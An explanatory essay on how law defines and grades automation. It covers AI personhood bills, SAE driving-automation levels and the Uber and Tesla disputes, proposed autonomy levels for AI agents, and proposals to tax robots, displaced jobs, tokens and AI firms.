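A Missouri House bill, *HB 1769*, would close that route. It would void any appointment of an AI system as an officer, director or manager of a company, and would bar AI systems from owning property or marrying. It would make the owner or user responsible for harm that an AI system causes, and the developer liable for defects. The bill would also declare all AI systems non-sentient, but its liability rules don't seem to depend on that. A more useful clause would let courts hold a parent company responsible if it deliberately underfunded a subsidiary to avoid paying for harm, which is the tactic that the insurer's $10,000 person would rely on.

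California has enacted a narrower exclusion. GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026) gives the text of the law, which Governor Newsom signed on September 30, 2026. The law excludes AI systems, autonomous agents and robots from the meaning of "person" and similar terms in seven state laws on matters such as public records, open meetings and environmental review. The legislature reasoned that AI could flood agencies with thousands or millions of requests and comments, and that AI systems lack consciousness, moral agency and membership in the political community. The law also provides that the exclusion implies nothing about the meaning of "person" in other laws.

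An AI system was almost certainly not a "person" under these California laws before, so explicitly excluding it changes little. The more important provision allows people to use AI agents for their own dealings with government, as long as the volume and frequency are "reasonably consistent with ordinary participation by a natural person". A resident can validly use an agent to file one request for police records, but probably not 5,000. California therefore still treats the agent as its user's instrument, but only up to a limit that the law leaves agencies to judge.

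## Grading automation in levels, as vehicle law does

Contract law can ignore how autonomous a shopping agent is, because its user owes the money either way. Traffic law has to consider how much of the driving a car does, because the person in the driver's seat needs to know whether to keep watching the road. Engineers have therefore divided driving automation into levels, and regulators have adopted their scale.

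The usual scale comes from SAE International, a standards body for vehicle engineers. Its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), commonly called J3016, separates driving into three jobs. The first two are steering and controlling speed, and watching the road and reacting to it. The third, which engineers call the fallback, is taking over when the system fails or meets conditions it can't handle. A feature's level also depends on its "operational design domain", the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions the maker designed it for.

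| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road | Taking over | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: no automation | driver | driver | driver | not applicable |
| 1: driver assistance | system does one, driver the other | driver | driver | limited |
| 2: partial | system | driver | driver | limited |
| 3: conditional | system | system | person, when the system asks | limited |
| 4: high | system | system | system | limited |
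| 5: full | system | system | system | wherever a typical driver could drive |

The biggest change comes between levels 2 and 3. A level 2 feature can miss things, so the driver has to watch the road throughout. With a level 3 feature for traffic jams, the driver can look away but must take over on request. A level 4 feature brings the car to a safe stop by itself if nobody responds.

SAE International assigns levels to features, not cars. One car might offer level 1 cruise control, level 2 highway assistance and level 4 valet parking, so its level depends on which feature is on. A higher level also doesn't mean greater technical achievement, since a level 3 feature that copes with mixed traffic in bad weather is harder to build than the level 4 airport shuttles that have run on closed tracks for decades.

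The best argument for levels is that automation comes in degrees, so a legislature can match people's duties to the degree. Suppose a woman in the driver's seat reads her email while the car drives. At level 2 she is neglecting her duty. At level 3 she is using the feature as intended, provided she responds when the car alerts her to take over. At level 4 she is a passenger who could be asleep. A single definition of "autonomous vehicle" would have to treat two of these cases alike. With levels, she also knows her duty before the trip, whereas the dismissed clerk's rights depended on what a manager happened to read.

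### Who assigns the level

A law that uses these levels relies on the manufacturer's classification. According to SAE International, no set of tests can conclusively establish a feature's level. The manufacturer assigns the level based on what it designed the feature to do, and uses the owner's manual and similar means to tell users what to expect. Poor performance doesn't automatically change the level. A level 5 feature stays at level 5 even if it encounters a road it can't drive, and a person who falls asleep while using a level 3 feature still has the job of taking over.

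An automation level describes what the driver and the system are each supposed to do, and a car's performance can't show that. A car that drives 1,000 miles without help may still need a driver who watches the road, because its maker doesn't trust it to drive the next mile alone. TechSpot's *Some Tesla owners are using Full Self-Driving for 95% of their trips* (2026) reported that the software those owners used was still level 2 and that the driver was responsible at all times. The drawback of defining levels this way is that a manufacturer may want to give its regulator a low level while its customers believe the level is higher.

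### Uber's supervised test cars

In December 2016 Uber began carrying passengers in San Francisco in self-driving Volvos. California required a permit to test autonomous vehicles, and Uber refused to apply for one. The Christian Science Monitor's *California lives up to its threat* explained that the state's definition depended on whether a car could drive without the "control or monitoring of a natural person". Uber pointed out that two engineers rode in every car. *State forces Uber to stop testing self-driving vehicles* (Reed, 2016) reported that Uber also compared its technology with driver aids in cars already on sale. The comparison mattered because California didn't regulate systems like Tesla's Autopilot as autonomous vehicles.

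The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) ordered Uber to stop on December 14, and Uber again refused to apply two days later. On December 21 the department revoked the registrations of 16 cars.

Uber's reading arguably fit the wording, since a car that needs watching can't yet drive without monitoring. But it would have exempted almost all tests from the testing rules, because firms test cars to develop abilities the cars don't yet have, and test cars usually carry someone who can step in. Under J3016, it is now "incorrect" to classify a test car as level 2 merely because a test driver supervises it, if the manufacturer is designing the feature for level 4. Defining the level by intent helps the regulator here, because a firm can't escape the definition by adding a person to the car.

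The DMV did not have to win that argument in court, because its formal ground for the revocation was narrower. *Uber Stops Self-Driving Test In California After DMV Pulls Registrations* (Schneider, 2016) reports that the department had issued the registrations improperly because the cars had not been marked as test vehicles. Uber stopped the program and looked for somewhere else to run it.

### Tesla's two descriptions of one system

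Tesla sells driver-assistance software that it has marketed as "Full Self-Driving". In letters to the DMV in late 2020, the company wrote that the software would still be "an SAE Level 2, advanced driver-assistance feature" after its release to all customers, according to Axios' *Tesla says "Full Self-Driving" software doesn't actually make cars autonomous* (2021). The letters listed things the test version couldn't recognize or respond to, including road debris, emergency vehicles and construction zones. CarBuzz quoted Tesla's statement that its feature for city streets "does not make it autonomous under the DMV's definition".

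Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, told investors he was "highly confident" the car would drive itself more reliably than a human within the year. Insurance Journal (2021) reported that, according to a DMV memo of a call with Tesla that March, a Tesla engineer conceded that a tweet by Musk "does not match engineering reality". Tesla's website advertised a system designed for trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat".

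Both descriptions concerned design intent, which determines the level under J3016. The letters described what Tesla was releasing, and the advertising described what it hoped to release later. The DMV accused Tesla of false advertising in November 2023 rather than trying to move FSD to a higher level. An administrative law judge heard the case in July 2025 and considered surveys of how people understood the marketing, according to Electrek. Daily Dot quoted the conclusion that a reasonable consumer would probably think the car could travel safely without a driver's "constant, undivided attention".

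The department adopted the judge's findings in December 2025. The judge had proposed suspending Tesla's licenses to manufacture and sell cars in the state for 30 days, according to California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025). The DMV put the manufacturing suspension on permanent hold and gave Tesla 60 days to deal with the term "Autopilot". Tesla had already changed the other name to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". It then stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing, and in February 2026 the DMV announced that there would be no suspension (California DMV, *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension*, 2026).

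Tesla also sued to overturn the finding. Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse 'Full Self-Driving' false advertising ruling* reported Tesla's complaint that the department had "wrongfully and baselessly" labeled it a false advertiser. No decision in the suit appears to have become public by early December.

In October 2026 Germany's transport ministry called the name of Tesla's "Full Self-Driving Supervised" misleading because the system doesn't do all of the driving. Tesla renamed it "Tesla Assisted Driving" in Europe (Lambert 2026, *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback*). On its new German page, Tesla still promises that the car will drive "almost anywhere" under supervision, and it still charges American customers $99 a month for "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)".

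Tesla has also postponed the version that would need no supervision. Lambert (2026) reported in *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones* that owners would get it only by adding their cars to Tesla's robotaxi fleet, which operates in small mapped areas. If that happens, the same car would presumably be at level 4 inside the zone and level 2 just outside it.

### Benavides v. Tesla

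On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour. It hit a parked SUV and the two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33 percent responsible for a fatal Autopilot crash. According to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), the verdict included $19.5 million in compensation for Benavides' estate, $23.1 million for Angulo and $200 million in punitive damages.

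Autopilot was a level 2 system, so watching the road was McGee's job. J3016 uses a similar example, in which a driver who neglects the road still has the role of driver. But the level doesn't determine whether the manufacturer made that job too easy to neglect. The plaintiffs argued, among other things, that Tesla let people use Autopilot on roads it wasn't designed for. J3016 describes level 3 and 4 features, but not level 2 features, as enforcing their own limits on where they operate. Tesla could therefore have described its system correctly under the standard and still have sold a defective product, which is a question for product liability law.

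Judge Beth Bloom refused to set the verdict aside in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it, Insurance Journal (2026) reported. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. In July the attorneys general of those three states asked the court to throw out the judgment or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. Based on the sums above, that limit would be about $128 million. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce objects in *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) that the verdict would require carmakers to adopt safety features that are not standard in the industry. The Chamber lists the case as pending.

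### Letting an official decide

In the United Kingdom, the government rather than the manufacturer decides whether a vehicle is classed as self-driving. Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a vehicle may drive itself on the road only if the government has authorized it. According to JD Supra's *Robotaxis, ADAS and the regulatory framework for self-driving vehicles in Great Britain*, to be authorized the vehicle must have a feature that lets it travel "autonomously", meaning that its equipment controls it and no individual is monitoring it or its surroundings "with a view to immediate driving intervention". It must also be able to do this safely and legally.

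The Act draws its main line where J3016 separates levels 2 and 3, at the point where nobody has to watch. It does not use the other levels, but it distinguishes two ways of using an authorized vehicle:

- With a *user-in-charge*, a person sits where they could take control but isn't driving. That person commits no offence because of the way the vehicle drives, with some exceptions, such as when the car has asked them to take over and the time allowed has run out. They keep a driver's other legal duties.
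- With *no user-in-charge*, the vehicle can drive itself for a whole journey, with only passengers or freight, or empty. A licensed operator has to oversee it.

Each authorized vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", such as its manufacturer, whose name appears on a public register. According to the law firm SHMA, this entity is primarily responsible for driving offences while the feature is on. An older act, from 2018, covers compensation for victims, and Simmons & Simmons expects in *Liability to Licensing* that it will remain the basis of civil claims.

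Both California disputes would probably have gone differently under this law. If FSD needs a watchful driver, it would fail the test however Tesla described it, and the Act also makes it an offence to market a vehicle in a way likely to confuse people about whether it can drive itself. Uber's cars would not have counted as travelling autonomously while an engineer stood ready to intervene, but the engineer would have remained the legal driver. A firm gains little by arguing for the lower classification if someone is legally responsible for the driving in either case.

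The regime has not yet been properly tested, because the government has delayed its full start from 2026 to late 2027, according to Wikipedia's article *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*. It will take up manufacturers' time, and officials will have to rely heavily on the manufacturers' own test data.

German law uses both methods. Since 2017 its Road Traffic Act has let drivers turn their attention away from the road while certain automated functions are on, provided they stay ready to take over. The manufacturer declares in the system's description that the car qualifies. A 2021 amendment requires vehicles that need no driver to have a federal permit, an approved operating area and a human "technical supervisor" who can switch them off remotely. After an accident, the vehicle's keeper is liable to the victims without proof of fault, so they don't need to know whether the person or the system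 was driving.

### Levels for AI agents

In 2025 and 2026 researchers proposed similar levels for AI agents, but they disagree about what to grade. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025) stays closest to the vehicle scale. It runs from L0, a hard-coded task, to L5, full autonomy in all conditions, and at L3 the agent decides when to hand control back to a person. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) ranges from systems that can do a single automated task to ones that can do every task without oversight. It grades agents because one that follows a fixed workflow may need little oversight, while one that acts independently may need safety checks and monitoring. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) argues that people give up more control with each step up the scale, and it opposes developing agents at the top level.

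*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) instead defines its five levels by the user's role. They run from operator, who directs the work, through collaborator, consultant and approver, to observer, who can only watch the work and, if necessary, stop it. The paper illustrates every level with the same request, for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States, and the same agent, whose underlying model does not change. It treats autonomy as a design decision separate from the agent's capability, much as SAE International treats a car's level.

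The main objection to levels is that an agent's level changes with its task and permissions. The insurer's claims agent pays claims under $500 by itself, so staff are observers for those claims, while the clerk is an approver for larger ones. If the insurer raises the limit to $5,000, the agent moves up a level for claims between $500 and $5,000, although its developer has changed nothing.

J3016 offers a partial answer, since it describes a feature by both its level and its operating conditions. The insurer's agent could likewise have one level for small claims and another for large ones. But driving is a single task with standard parts, and the carmaker decides which features to include. An agent with access to email, a web browser and a bank account can take on tasks that nobody listed in advance. The deployer, rather than the developer, often sets its permissions, so a developer that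 had to state the agent's level before selling it would be guessing.

*Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) uses two scales. One grades what an agent can do, based on its perception, reasoning, planning, action and adaptation. The other sets how much autonomy an organization allows it. The capability grade informs the autonomy level but doesn't determine it, so a firm may limit a very capable agent to giving advice.

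For legal duties, it is probably better to grade the autonomy an agent is allowed than its capability. An auditor can look up the insurer's $500 limit and when someone changed it, whereas capability has to be estimated from tests. However, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), most evaluations of agents' autonomy rely on capability benchmarks.

Grading by the user's role leaves one more gap, because *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* allows an agent's user to be another agent. If the insurer installs a second program to approve the first one's payments, the claims agent drops from the observer level to the approver level, even though no person has looked at any claim. A legislature that borrowed the scale would have to require a human approver.

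## Taxing automation: robots, displaced jobs or tokens

An autonomy level doesn't give a tax office an amount to tax, so tax proposals have to measure something else. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) sorts the options by who would pay. Only four of the 34 options tax automation itself: a robot tax, a layoff tax, a surcharge for displaced workers, and equal tax treatment of labor and capital. Most of the others tax things that are easier to find, such as data centers, chips and company profits.

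In May 2026, Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* reported that nobody had introduced an AI tax bill in Congress. Between June and September, members introduced at least five bills that would tax AI or end its tax breaks. None appears to have become law.

### The arguments for and against

The case for taxing automation starts with payroll taxes. In the US, an employer and a worker together pay 15.3 percent of most wages toward Social Security and Medicare, the public programs for pensions and older people's health care. Neither program receives payroll tax when a machine does the same work. If a clerk and a program would each cost an insurer $50,000 before payroll tax, the employer's half of the tax adds $3,825 to the clerk's cost, so the insurer has a reason to choose the program even if the clerk is slightly better. The economists Daron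 Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo estimated in 2020 that the effective US tax rate on labor was above 25 percent, against about 5 percent on equipment and software. Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder, complains that the system "nudges you toward replacing people with machines" (Osmonbekov, 2026, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*).

The other argument is about revenue. Ramzanali notes that about three-quarters of federal revenue comes from taxes on labor. The Congressional Budget Office expects $1.8 trillion from payroll taxes in 2026 and $404 billion from corporate taxes, Bloomberg Government reported. If income moved from wages to profits, the government would collect less from an economy of the same size. The insurer's eight dismissed clerks earned a combined $400,000 a year, so Social Security and Medicare lose $61,200 a year while the clerks are out of work, and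 nothing if they find similar jobs.

Opponents object that such a tax falls on productivity. If software can settle insurance claims that used to take eight people, those people can do other work, and a tax that stops the insurer from installing the software gives up that gain. Douglas Holtz-Eakin, president of the American Action Forum, a think tank, told Bloomberg Government that AI may change how people earn income, but governments can still tax income and consumption. Muresianu's *When Taxing AI, Don't Reinvent the Wheel* favors shifting toward taxing consumption however far AI advances. Leddy's *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* reports that two Brookings Institution economists expect an AI tax to do far less than its supporters hope and would tax capital more heavily instead.

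The insurer's accounts partly support the opponents. Suppose the agent uses 4 billion tokens a year at $5 per million, and this $20,000 is its only cost. The insurer saves $400,000 in wages and $30,600 in its own share of payroll tax, so its profit rises by $410,600. At the standard federal rate of 21 percent, it owes another $86,226 in corporate income tax, which is more than the lost payroll tax.

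That result depends on the insurer keeping the savings and paying the standard 21 percent rate. Competition may force it to cut premiums, and large companies often pay far less than the standard rate. Ramzanali cites an effective rate of 2.4 percent for Microsoft, at which the insurer would owe less than $10,000. The clerks also stop paying income tax, and the insurer's tax wouldn't go to Social Security or Medicare unless Congress sent it there.

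Some opponents want to ban such taxes in advance. *The Artificial Intelligence Tax Non-Discrimination Act*, a model law that the conservative American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC) offers to state legislators, would prohibit taxes aimed specifically at the computing power that AI systems use. Enforcing the ban, like collecting the tax, would require a definition of that computing power.

### Counting robots

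The European Parliament tried to define a robot in February 2017, in the same resolution that floated "electronic persons". It asked the European Commission for a common EU definition and listed five characteristics of a "smart robot":

- It gains autonomy through sensors or by exchanging data with its environment, and it analyzes those data.
- It learns from experience and interaction (this one was optional).
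- It has at least a minor physical support.
- It adapts its behavior and actions to its environment.
- It is not alive in the biological sense.

The Parliament wanted the definition mainly for rules on liability and safety. An earlier draft had also suggested that companies might have to report how much robots and AI contributed to their results, so that governments could base taxes and social security contributions on that figure. The Parliament kept the definition and rejected a levy on robot owners to pay for retraining workers.

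The five criteria would have made a poor tax base because they don't depend on whether a machine replaces workers. A welding arm that repeats a fixed motion without sensors would go untaxed even if it replaced three welders, while a robot vacuum cleaner that maps the room would probably be taxed even if nobody lost a job to it. The insurer's agent would presumably fail the physical test because it has no body, although a developer's opponent could argue that a server is a "minor physical support".

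Manufacturers have a narrower definition. The international standard for industrial robots requires, roughly, an automatically controlled and reprogrammable manipulator with at least three axes of movement. This excludes robot vacuum cleaners and all software, but it leaves unclear how to count robots. Six arms that share one controller could be one robot or six. Holtz-Eakin asked, "What counts as one robot?" A flat tax per robot would encourage factories to buy one large machine instead of several small ones. A tax on the purchase price would avoid this, but it would encourage sellers to charge little for the arm and a lot for its software and maintenance.

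Economists who calculate how high a robot tax should be mostly leave this problem aside. Joao Guerreiro, Sergio Rebelo and Pedro Teles, in *Should Robots Be Taxed?* (2022), model an economy in which robots compete with workers in routine jobs. Taxing robots raises those workers' wages and narrows inequality, but also reduces output. In their model, the tax is worthwhile only while people who chose routine jobs before the robots came are still working. Younger people can choose other occupations, so the best rate is zero once the older group has retired.

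In *Robots, Trade, and Luddism* (2023), Arnaud Costinot and Iván Werning derive a formula for a robot tax based on how much robots change wages at each point of the income scale. Using estimates for US industrial robots, they get a tax of between 1 and 3.7 percent. Their model assumes that the government can identify robots and tax them separately from other equipment. With rates this low, the government could lose much of the benefit if firms relabeled even a modest number of robots as other equipment. The estimates also come from factory machines, so they are weak evidence about the right rate for an AI agent that processes claims.

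### The displaced worker's wage

In a 2017 interview, Bill Gates said that a factory worker who does $50,000 of work a year pays tax on it, and suggested taxing a robot that does the same job at a similar level. The robot has no money, so its owner would pay, unless a law made the robot an electronic person with its own funds.

Displaced jobs are the tax base most clearly linked to the problem. If "a similar level" means payroll tax, the insurer would pay 15.3 percent of the eight clerks' wages, or $61,200, the same amount that Social Security and Medicare lost. But an auditor would have to establish that the agent took over those eight jobs, what the jobs would pay now, and when the charge should end. If eight clerks retire over three years and the insurer doesn't replace them, it is hard to say whether the agent displaced anyone. A rival insurer that opened last year with three clerks and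 the same software would owe nothing for doing the same business, because it has never dismissed anybody.

In *Robot Taxation* (2024), Dimitropoulou treats a "deemed salary" as an inadequate tax base, in part because it exceeds what the employer gains from replacing the worker. The employer still has to pay for the agent. In *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Faivre and Cen call payroll tax the most natural fit in concept, but doubt that the "pay" of an AI "worker" is easy to measure. They suggest that profits would be easier.

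*Should Robots Pay Taxes?* (2018), by the legal scholars Ryan Abbott and Bret Bogenschneider, offers several ways around the problem. One is an automation tax modeled on US unemployment insurance, in which employers who lay off more workers pay higher contributions. The tax office would not need a salary figure for the robot, but it would need to know why each worker left. For that it would rely on employers' own accounts of their layoffs, as New York's data on automation and layoffs already do.

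They also suggest a "corporate self-employment tax" on companies that earn high profits with few employees. A tax office could calculate it from the ratio of profit to pay, using figures that companies already report. If the insurer made $2 million in profit and paid its 20 clerks $1 million in total, its ratio was 2. With 12 clerks and the extra $410,600 of profit, the ratio is about 4. Nobody has to prove what the agent did. But a company whose income comes from one old patent also has a high ratio, even if it has automated nothing.

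### Withdrawing a tax break

In 2017 South Korea cut its tax credit for investment in automation equipment by up to two percentage points. A company whose credit fell from 3 percent to 1 percent would save 1 million won in tax for every 100 million won it spent, down from 3 million. The government was still subsidizing automation and never taxed robots, although the change is often called the first robot tax. Faivre and Cen mention research suggesting that the policy could be a cost-effective way to create jobs.

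The Korean method of reducing a tax credit has an advantage in defining which equipment is covered, because the tax office can rely on companies' own claims. A company that wants the credit has to show that its equipment qualifies, whereas a company facing a tax has an incentive to argue that its equipment isn't covered.

Senator Mark Warner's bill of July 2026 loses this advantage. According to the Tax Foundation, a think tank that generally favors lower taxes on investment, the bill would stop businesses from deducting the full cost of equipment in an "AI data center" in the year they buy it. On $10 million of servers, that deduction saves a company $2.1 million in tax in the first year. If the company had to spread the deduction evenly over five years, it would save the same total at $420,000 a year.

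A data center counts if the owner uses it "at least 20 percent" for developing or operating AI. An owner with two equal centers could use 19 percent of each for AI and keep the deduction for both. If it used 30 percent of one and 8 percent of the other, it would do the same amount of AI work but lose the deduction for the first. The share also depends on what the auditor measures. AI chips draw much more power than ordinary servers, so AI could use more than 20 percent of a center's electricity while taking up a small part of its floor space.

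### Counting tokens

A token tax avoids having to determine which machine replaced which worker. Casar, who sponsors one such bill, pointed out in The American Prospect that AI companies already track usage to charge their largest customers. But people use "token tax" to mean at least two things.

One kind of token tax is a fixed amount per token. Tom Steyer, then a candidate for governor of California, proposed "a fraction of a cent" for every unit of data that large AI companies process, without specifying the fraction. The investor Mark Cuban suggested less than 50 cents per million tokens, according to Digital Today. The other kind is a percentage of what customers pay. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has suggested 3 percent of the revenue from using models, Osmonbekov reported. Bloomberg Government also lists this as a token tax, although collecting it doesn't require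 counting tokens.

A tax of a hundredth of a cent per token, which fits the description "a fraction of a cent", would raise $400,000 on the insurer's 4 billion tokens, 20 times the bill for the tokens themselves. Cuban's rate would raise at most $2,000 and Amodei's $600. To bring in the lost $61,200, the tax would have to be $15.30 per million tokens, which would roughly quadruple the price.

Now suppose the developer switches to a terser model that makes the same decisions with a quarter of the tokens. The table shows the yearly tax if it costs the same $5 per million tokens, and if it costs $20.

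| Tax | 4 billion tokens at $5 per million | 1 billion tokens at $5 per million | 1 billion tokens at $20 per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15.3 percent of the eight clerks' wages | $61,200 | $61,200 | $61,200 |
| 0.01 cent per token | $400,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| 50 cents per million tokens | $2,000 | $500 | $500 |
| 3 percent of revenue from the model | $600 | $150 | $600 |

The agent handles the same claims in every column, and the eight clerks are still out of work. Whether the falling tax is a fault depends on what the tax is for. Faivre and Cen expect a tax on AI's electricity use to lead some developers to design models that produce fewer tokens. That would be a success for a government that wants to save electricity, but a government that wants to replace payroll revenue would have a smaller tax base and just as much revenue to replace.

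Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, make the most developed case for taxing tokens. They favor adding a percentage to the customer's bill, and they argue that the tax should go to the customer's country, so that countries without their own AI companies also collect revenue. They think tokens track the value of the work better than computing operations do, because a developer can halve the operations needed for the same 1,000 tokens, which would halve a tax on operations. They would still welcome combining the two taxes. Their argument against relying on operations is fair, but it also applies to tokens, since a developer can cut the tokens needed for the same decision.

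Irwin and colleagues acknowledge that tokens are hard to count. The number of tokens in a sentence depends on the language and on the software that splits it. A company can split the same text in more than one way, secretly substitute a cheaper model, or run hidden reasoning steps whose tokens an outside auditor can't see. They propose that cloud providers check the counts first. If that fails, the tax office would charge an average rate for that type of model, and as a last resort auditors would inspect the model itself. They describe the first two methods as unsolved research problems. A company that runs an open model on its own machines has no cloud provider to check its counts.

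#### Business use

Supporters of token taxes also disagree about whether businesses that use AI, such as the insurer, should pay. Irwin and colleagues would tax only final consumption, so a chatbot that one business sells to another would be exempt. They follow the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood, who want to tax final services and spare productive investment, because a tax on what firms use to produce things distorts how they produce them. Steyer's campaign, by contrast, said his tax would cover large-scale corporate use and not consumers.

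The economists' version taxes a person who asks a chatbot for a recipe but not an insurer that replaces eight clerks. That is defensible if the aim is to raise money with little damage to the economy. But the tax does nothing about the employer's incentive to replace people, which started the argument about payroll.

#### Casar's and Kelly's bills

Casar's AI Tax and Work Protection Act, introduced with two other Democrats in August 2026, combines the two approaches. Large AI companies would pay tax on the value of their tokens or on their AI revenue, whichever gives the larger amount. Osmonbekov reported rates of 2 percent for tokens and 3 percent for revenue while unemployment is 5 percent or less, with higher rates as it rises. At these rates, if a company sells its tokens at market value, the revenue calculation always gives the larger tax. The token calculation gives more only when the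 tokens are worth over one and a half times the revenue, for example because the company gives many of them away. For most sales, the bill would therefore tax revenue, although its sponsors speak of taxing tokens.

The tax on the insurer's $20,000 of tokens would be $600. The sponsors say the bill would help cancel out the tax advantage of automating a job (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers*, 2026). At the starting rate, the tax would recover about 1 percent of the payroll tax that the eight jobs brought in.

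The bill needs a different rule for open-weight models because anyone can download and run them without buying tokens. For these models, the company that deploys the model pays the tax if it uses the model "to reduce workforce costs". This closes the gap that Irwin and colleagues worry about, but it brings back the question of displaced workers. An insurer that ran an agent on an open model would have to explain its layoffs, while one that bought the same agent from an outside firm would not.

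The official record of the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. Congress, lists 15 U.S.C. 9401, which contains the federal definition of AI, among the statutes the bill cites. If the tax depends on that definition, it would shrink if Congress narrowed the definition.

Senator Mark Kelly's bill, introduced in September, would tax digital advertising, AI usage and the "excess profits" of AI firms, according to Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly's labor-focused 'AI Horizon Fund'* (2026). The tax columnist Andrew Leahey (2026) objected that the bill taxes "computational processing" by the unit but defines the unit as 10 kilobytes of data. English text takes roughly four bytes per token, so the insurer's 4 billion tokens would come to about 16 gigabytes, or 1.6 million units, if all of them counted. A few hours of high-quality generated video can take up as much space.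 Kilobytes are easier to define than tokens, but they are a poor measure of how much computing or human work a file represents.

Electricity is easier to measure than either, because utilities already meter it. Representative Andrea Salinas would charge data centers with more than 1 megawatt of capacity 1 cent per kilowatt-hour, and expects to raise $1.76 billion a year, Leddy reported. That implies taxing 176 billion kilowatt-hours a year. The rate would be the same for a data center that streams films as for one that runs claims agents.

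### Taxing profits or taking shares

Governments could tax the companies that make AI without measuring automation, but the leading developers have little profit to tax. Ramzanali writes that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI pay no federal corporate income tax because they are not profitable. A tax on excess profits would also require officials to decide how much profit is normal. Faivre and Cen point out that a general corporate tax can't separate a company's AI profits from those of its other businesses.

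*Sharing the Algorithm*, by Jeremy Bearer-Friend, a law professor at George Washington University, and Sarah Polcz, proposes that generative AI companies pay tax in stock. A company with no profit can still issue shares, and the public gains if the company later succeeds. Peter Coy reported in a New York Times column, which TaxProf Blog reprinted, that Sanders took up the idea of a public stake after seeing an article by the two professors.

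In June 2026 Sanders introduced a U.S. Senate bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, that would make AI companies issue new shares to the Treasury until it holds half of the total. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million, halving existing owners' stakes. It would owe the Treasury more shares whenever it issued others, so that later stock sales would not dilute the government.

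The tax would apply to any company with more than $200 million a year in receipts from AI data centers, AI computing equipment, AI services or "advanced robotics", though news reports often describe it as a tax on OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. "AI services" means developing, distributing or selling a model trained with at least 10^25 operations, the threshold EU regulators use for systemic risk. The equipment clause would cover chipmakers that supply AI data centers.

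The robotics clause brings back a definition of automation, covering a mechanical system that uses AI to do commercial or industrial tasks "with partial or full independence from direct human control". A warehouse cart that uses AI to steer around people would qualify even if a worker loads it and tells it where to go. The test is loose, but meeting it can have large consequences. A company that sold $201 million of these carts would owe half its shares, while one that sold $199 million would owe nothing.

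The insurer would owe nothing under this bill because it only uses an agent that someone else built. The agent's developer might owe half its stock, regardless of whether its customers dismissed or hired clerks.

### Minimal human intervention in EU tax law

Tax officials in the European Union already routinely apply a definition of automation from the rules on value-added tax (VAT), a tax on goods and services. The rules define an "electronically supplied service" as one that is delivered over the internet or another network, that would be impossible without information technology, and whose supply is "essentially automated and involving minimal human intervention".

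A Spanish course made up of recorded lessons and exercises marked by software is an electronically supplied service, but the same course taught live by a teacher over a video link is not. The rules expressly exclude lessons that a teacher gives over the internet, because the network is then only a means of communication, as it is when a lawyer advises a client by email.

The buyer's country has long taxed automated courses sold to consumers, while live teaching followed other rules. Since January 2025, EU law has assigned most live online classes to the buyer's country too, so whether a course is classed as automated or live now affects the amount of tax more than which country collects it. A private teacher's live lessons in a school subject can be exempt from VAT, while a company selling an automated course generally charges the full rate, which at 20 percent adds €20 to a €100 course.

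The test works for reasons that would not easily carry over to a robot tax. The tax base is the price, which appears on the invoice whether or not a person did the work. The seller knows how many teachers it employs, and an inspector can check timetables and payroll. The word "minimal" also makes it harder to escape the definition by adding a token person, so a company can't take its recorded course outside it by paying somebody to watch the server. A token person would have been enough to escape the port contract's ban on equipment "devoid of human interaction".

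The definition gives no number for "minimal", so it is arguable whether a recorded course with one live hour a month qualifies. A course in which an AI tutor speaks with each pupil does qualify, because the seller supplies no human teacher, however closely the conversation resembles one with a person.

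## Regulating conduct without defining the machine

Under the VAT rules, an inspector has to decide how much of an online course a person supplied. Many older laws, including the contract law that applies to a refused insurance claim, don't require anyone to work out how much a person did. Some scholars think laws on robots and AI should also require or prohibit conduct without defining the machine.

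Casey and Lemley (2020), in *You Might Be a Robot*, a law review article by two Stanford legal scholars, doubt that there is a "right" definition of a robot or of AI. The technologies vary widely and change quickly, so even a careful definition may soon cover too much, too little or nothing that matters. Their advice to policymakers runs in order of preference:

- Regulate behavior wherever possible, or as they put it, "verbs, not nouns".
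- Where a law has to separate robots from people or from other machines, decide case by case, using six functional criteria in place of a definition. They call this "Turing's Razor", after the computer scientist Alan Turing, who proposed judging a machine's intelligence by its behavior.
- Let courts apply those criteria, because courts are generally better placed to do so than legislators.
- If a law must have a definition, let a regulator take the lead in writing it, and keep it as short-term as possible.

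### Laws that caught the wrong thing

A US computer-crime statute of the 1980s protected "federal interest computers". *How Laws Will Tell Humans From Robots Is No Joke* (Insurance Journal, 2019), a column about Casey and Lemley's article, repeats their remark that many refrigerators technically meet the definition of that term. The statute's drafters had not foreseen how many ordinary objects would contain a computer.

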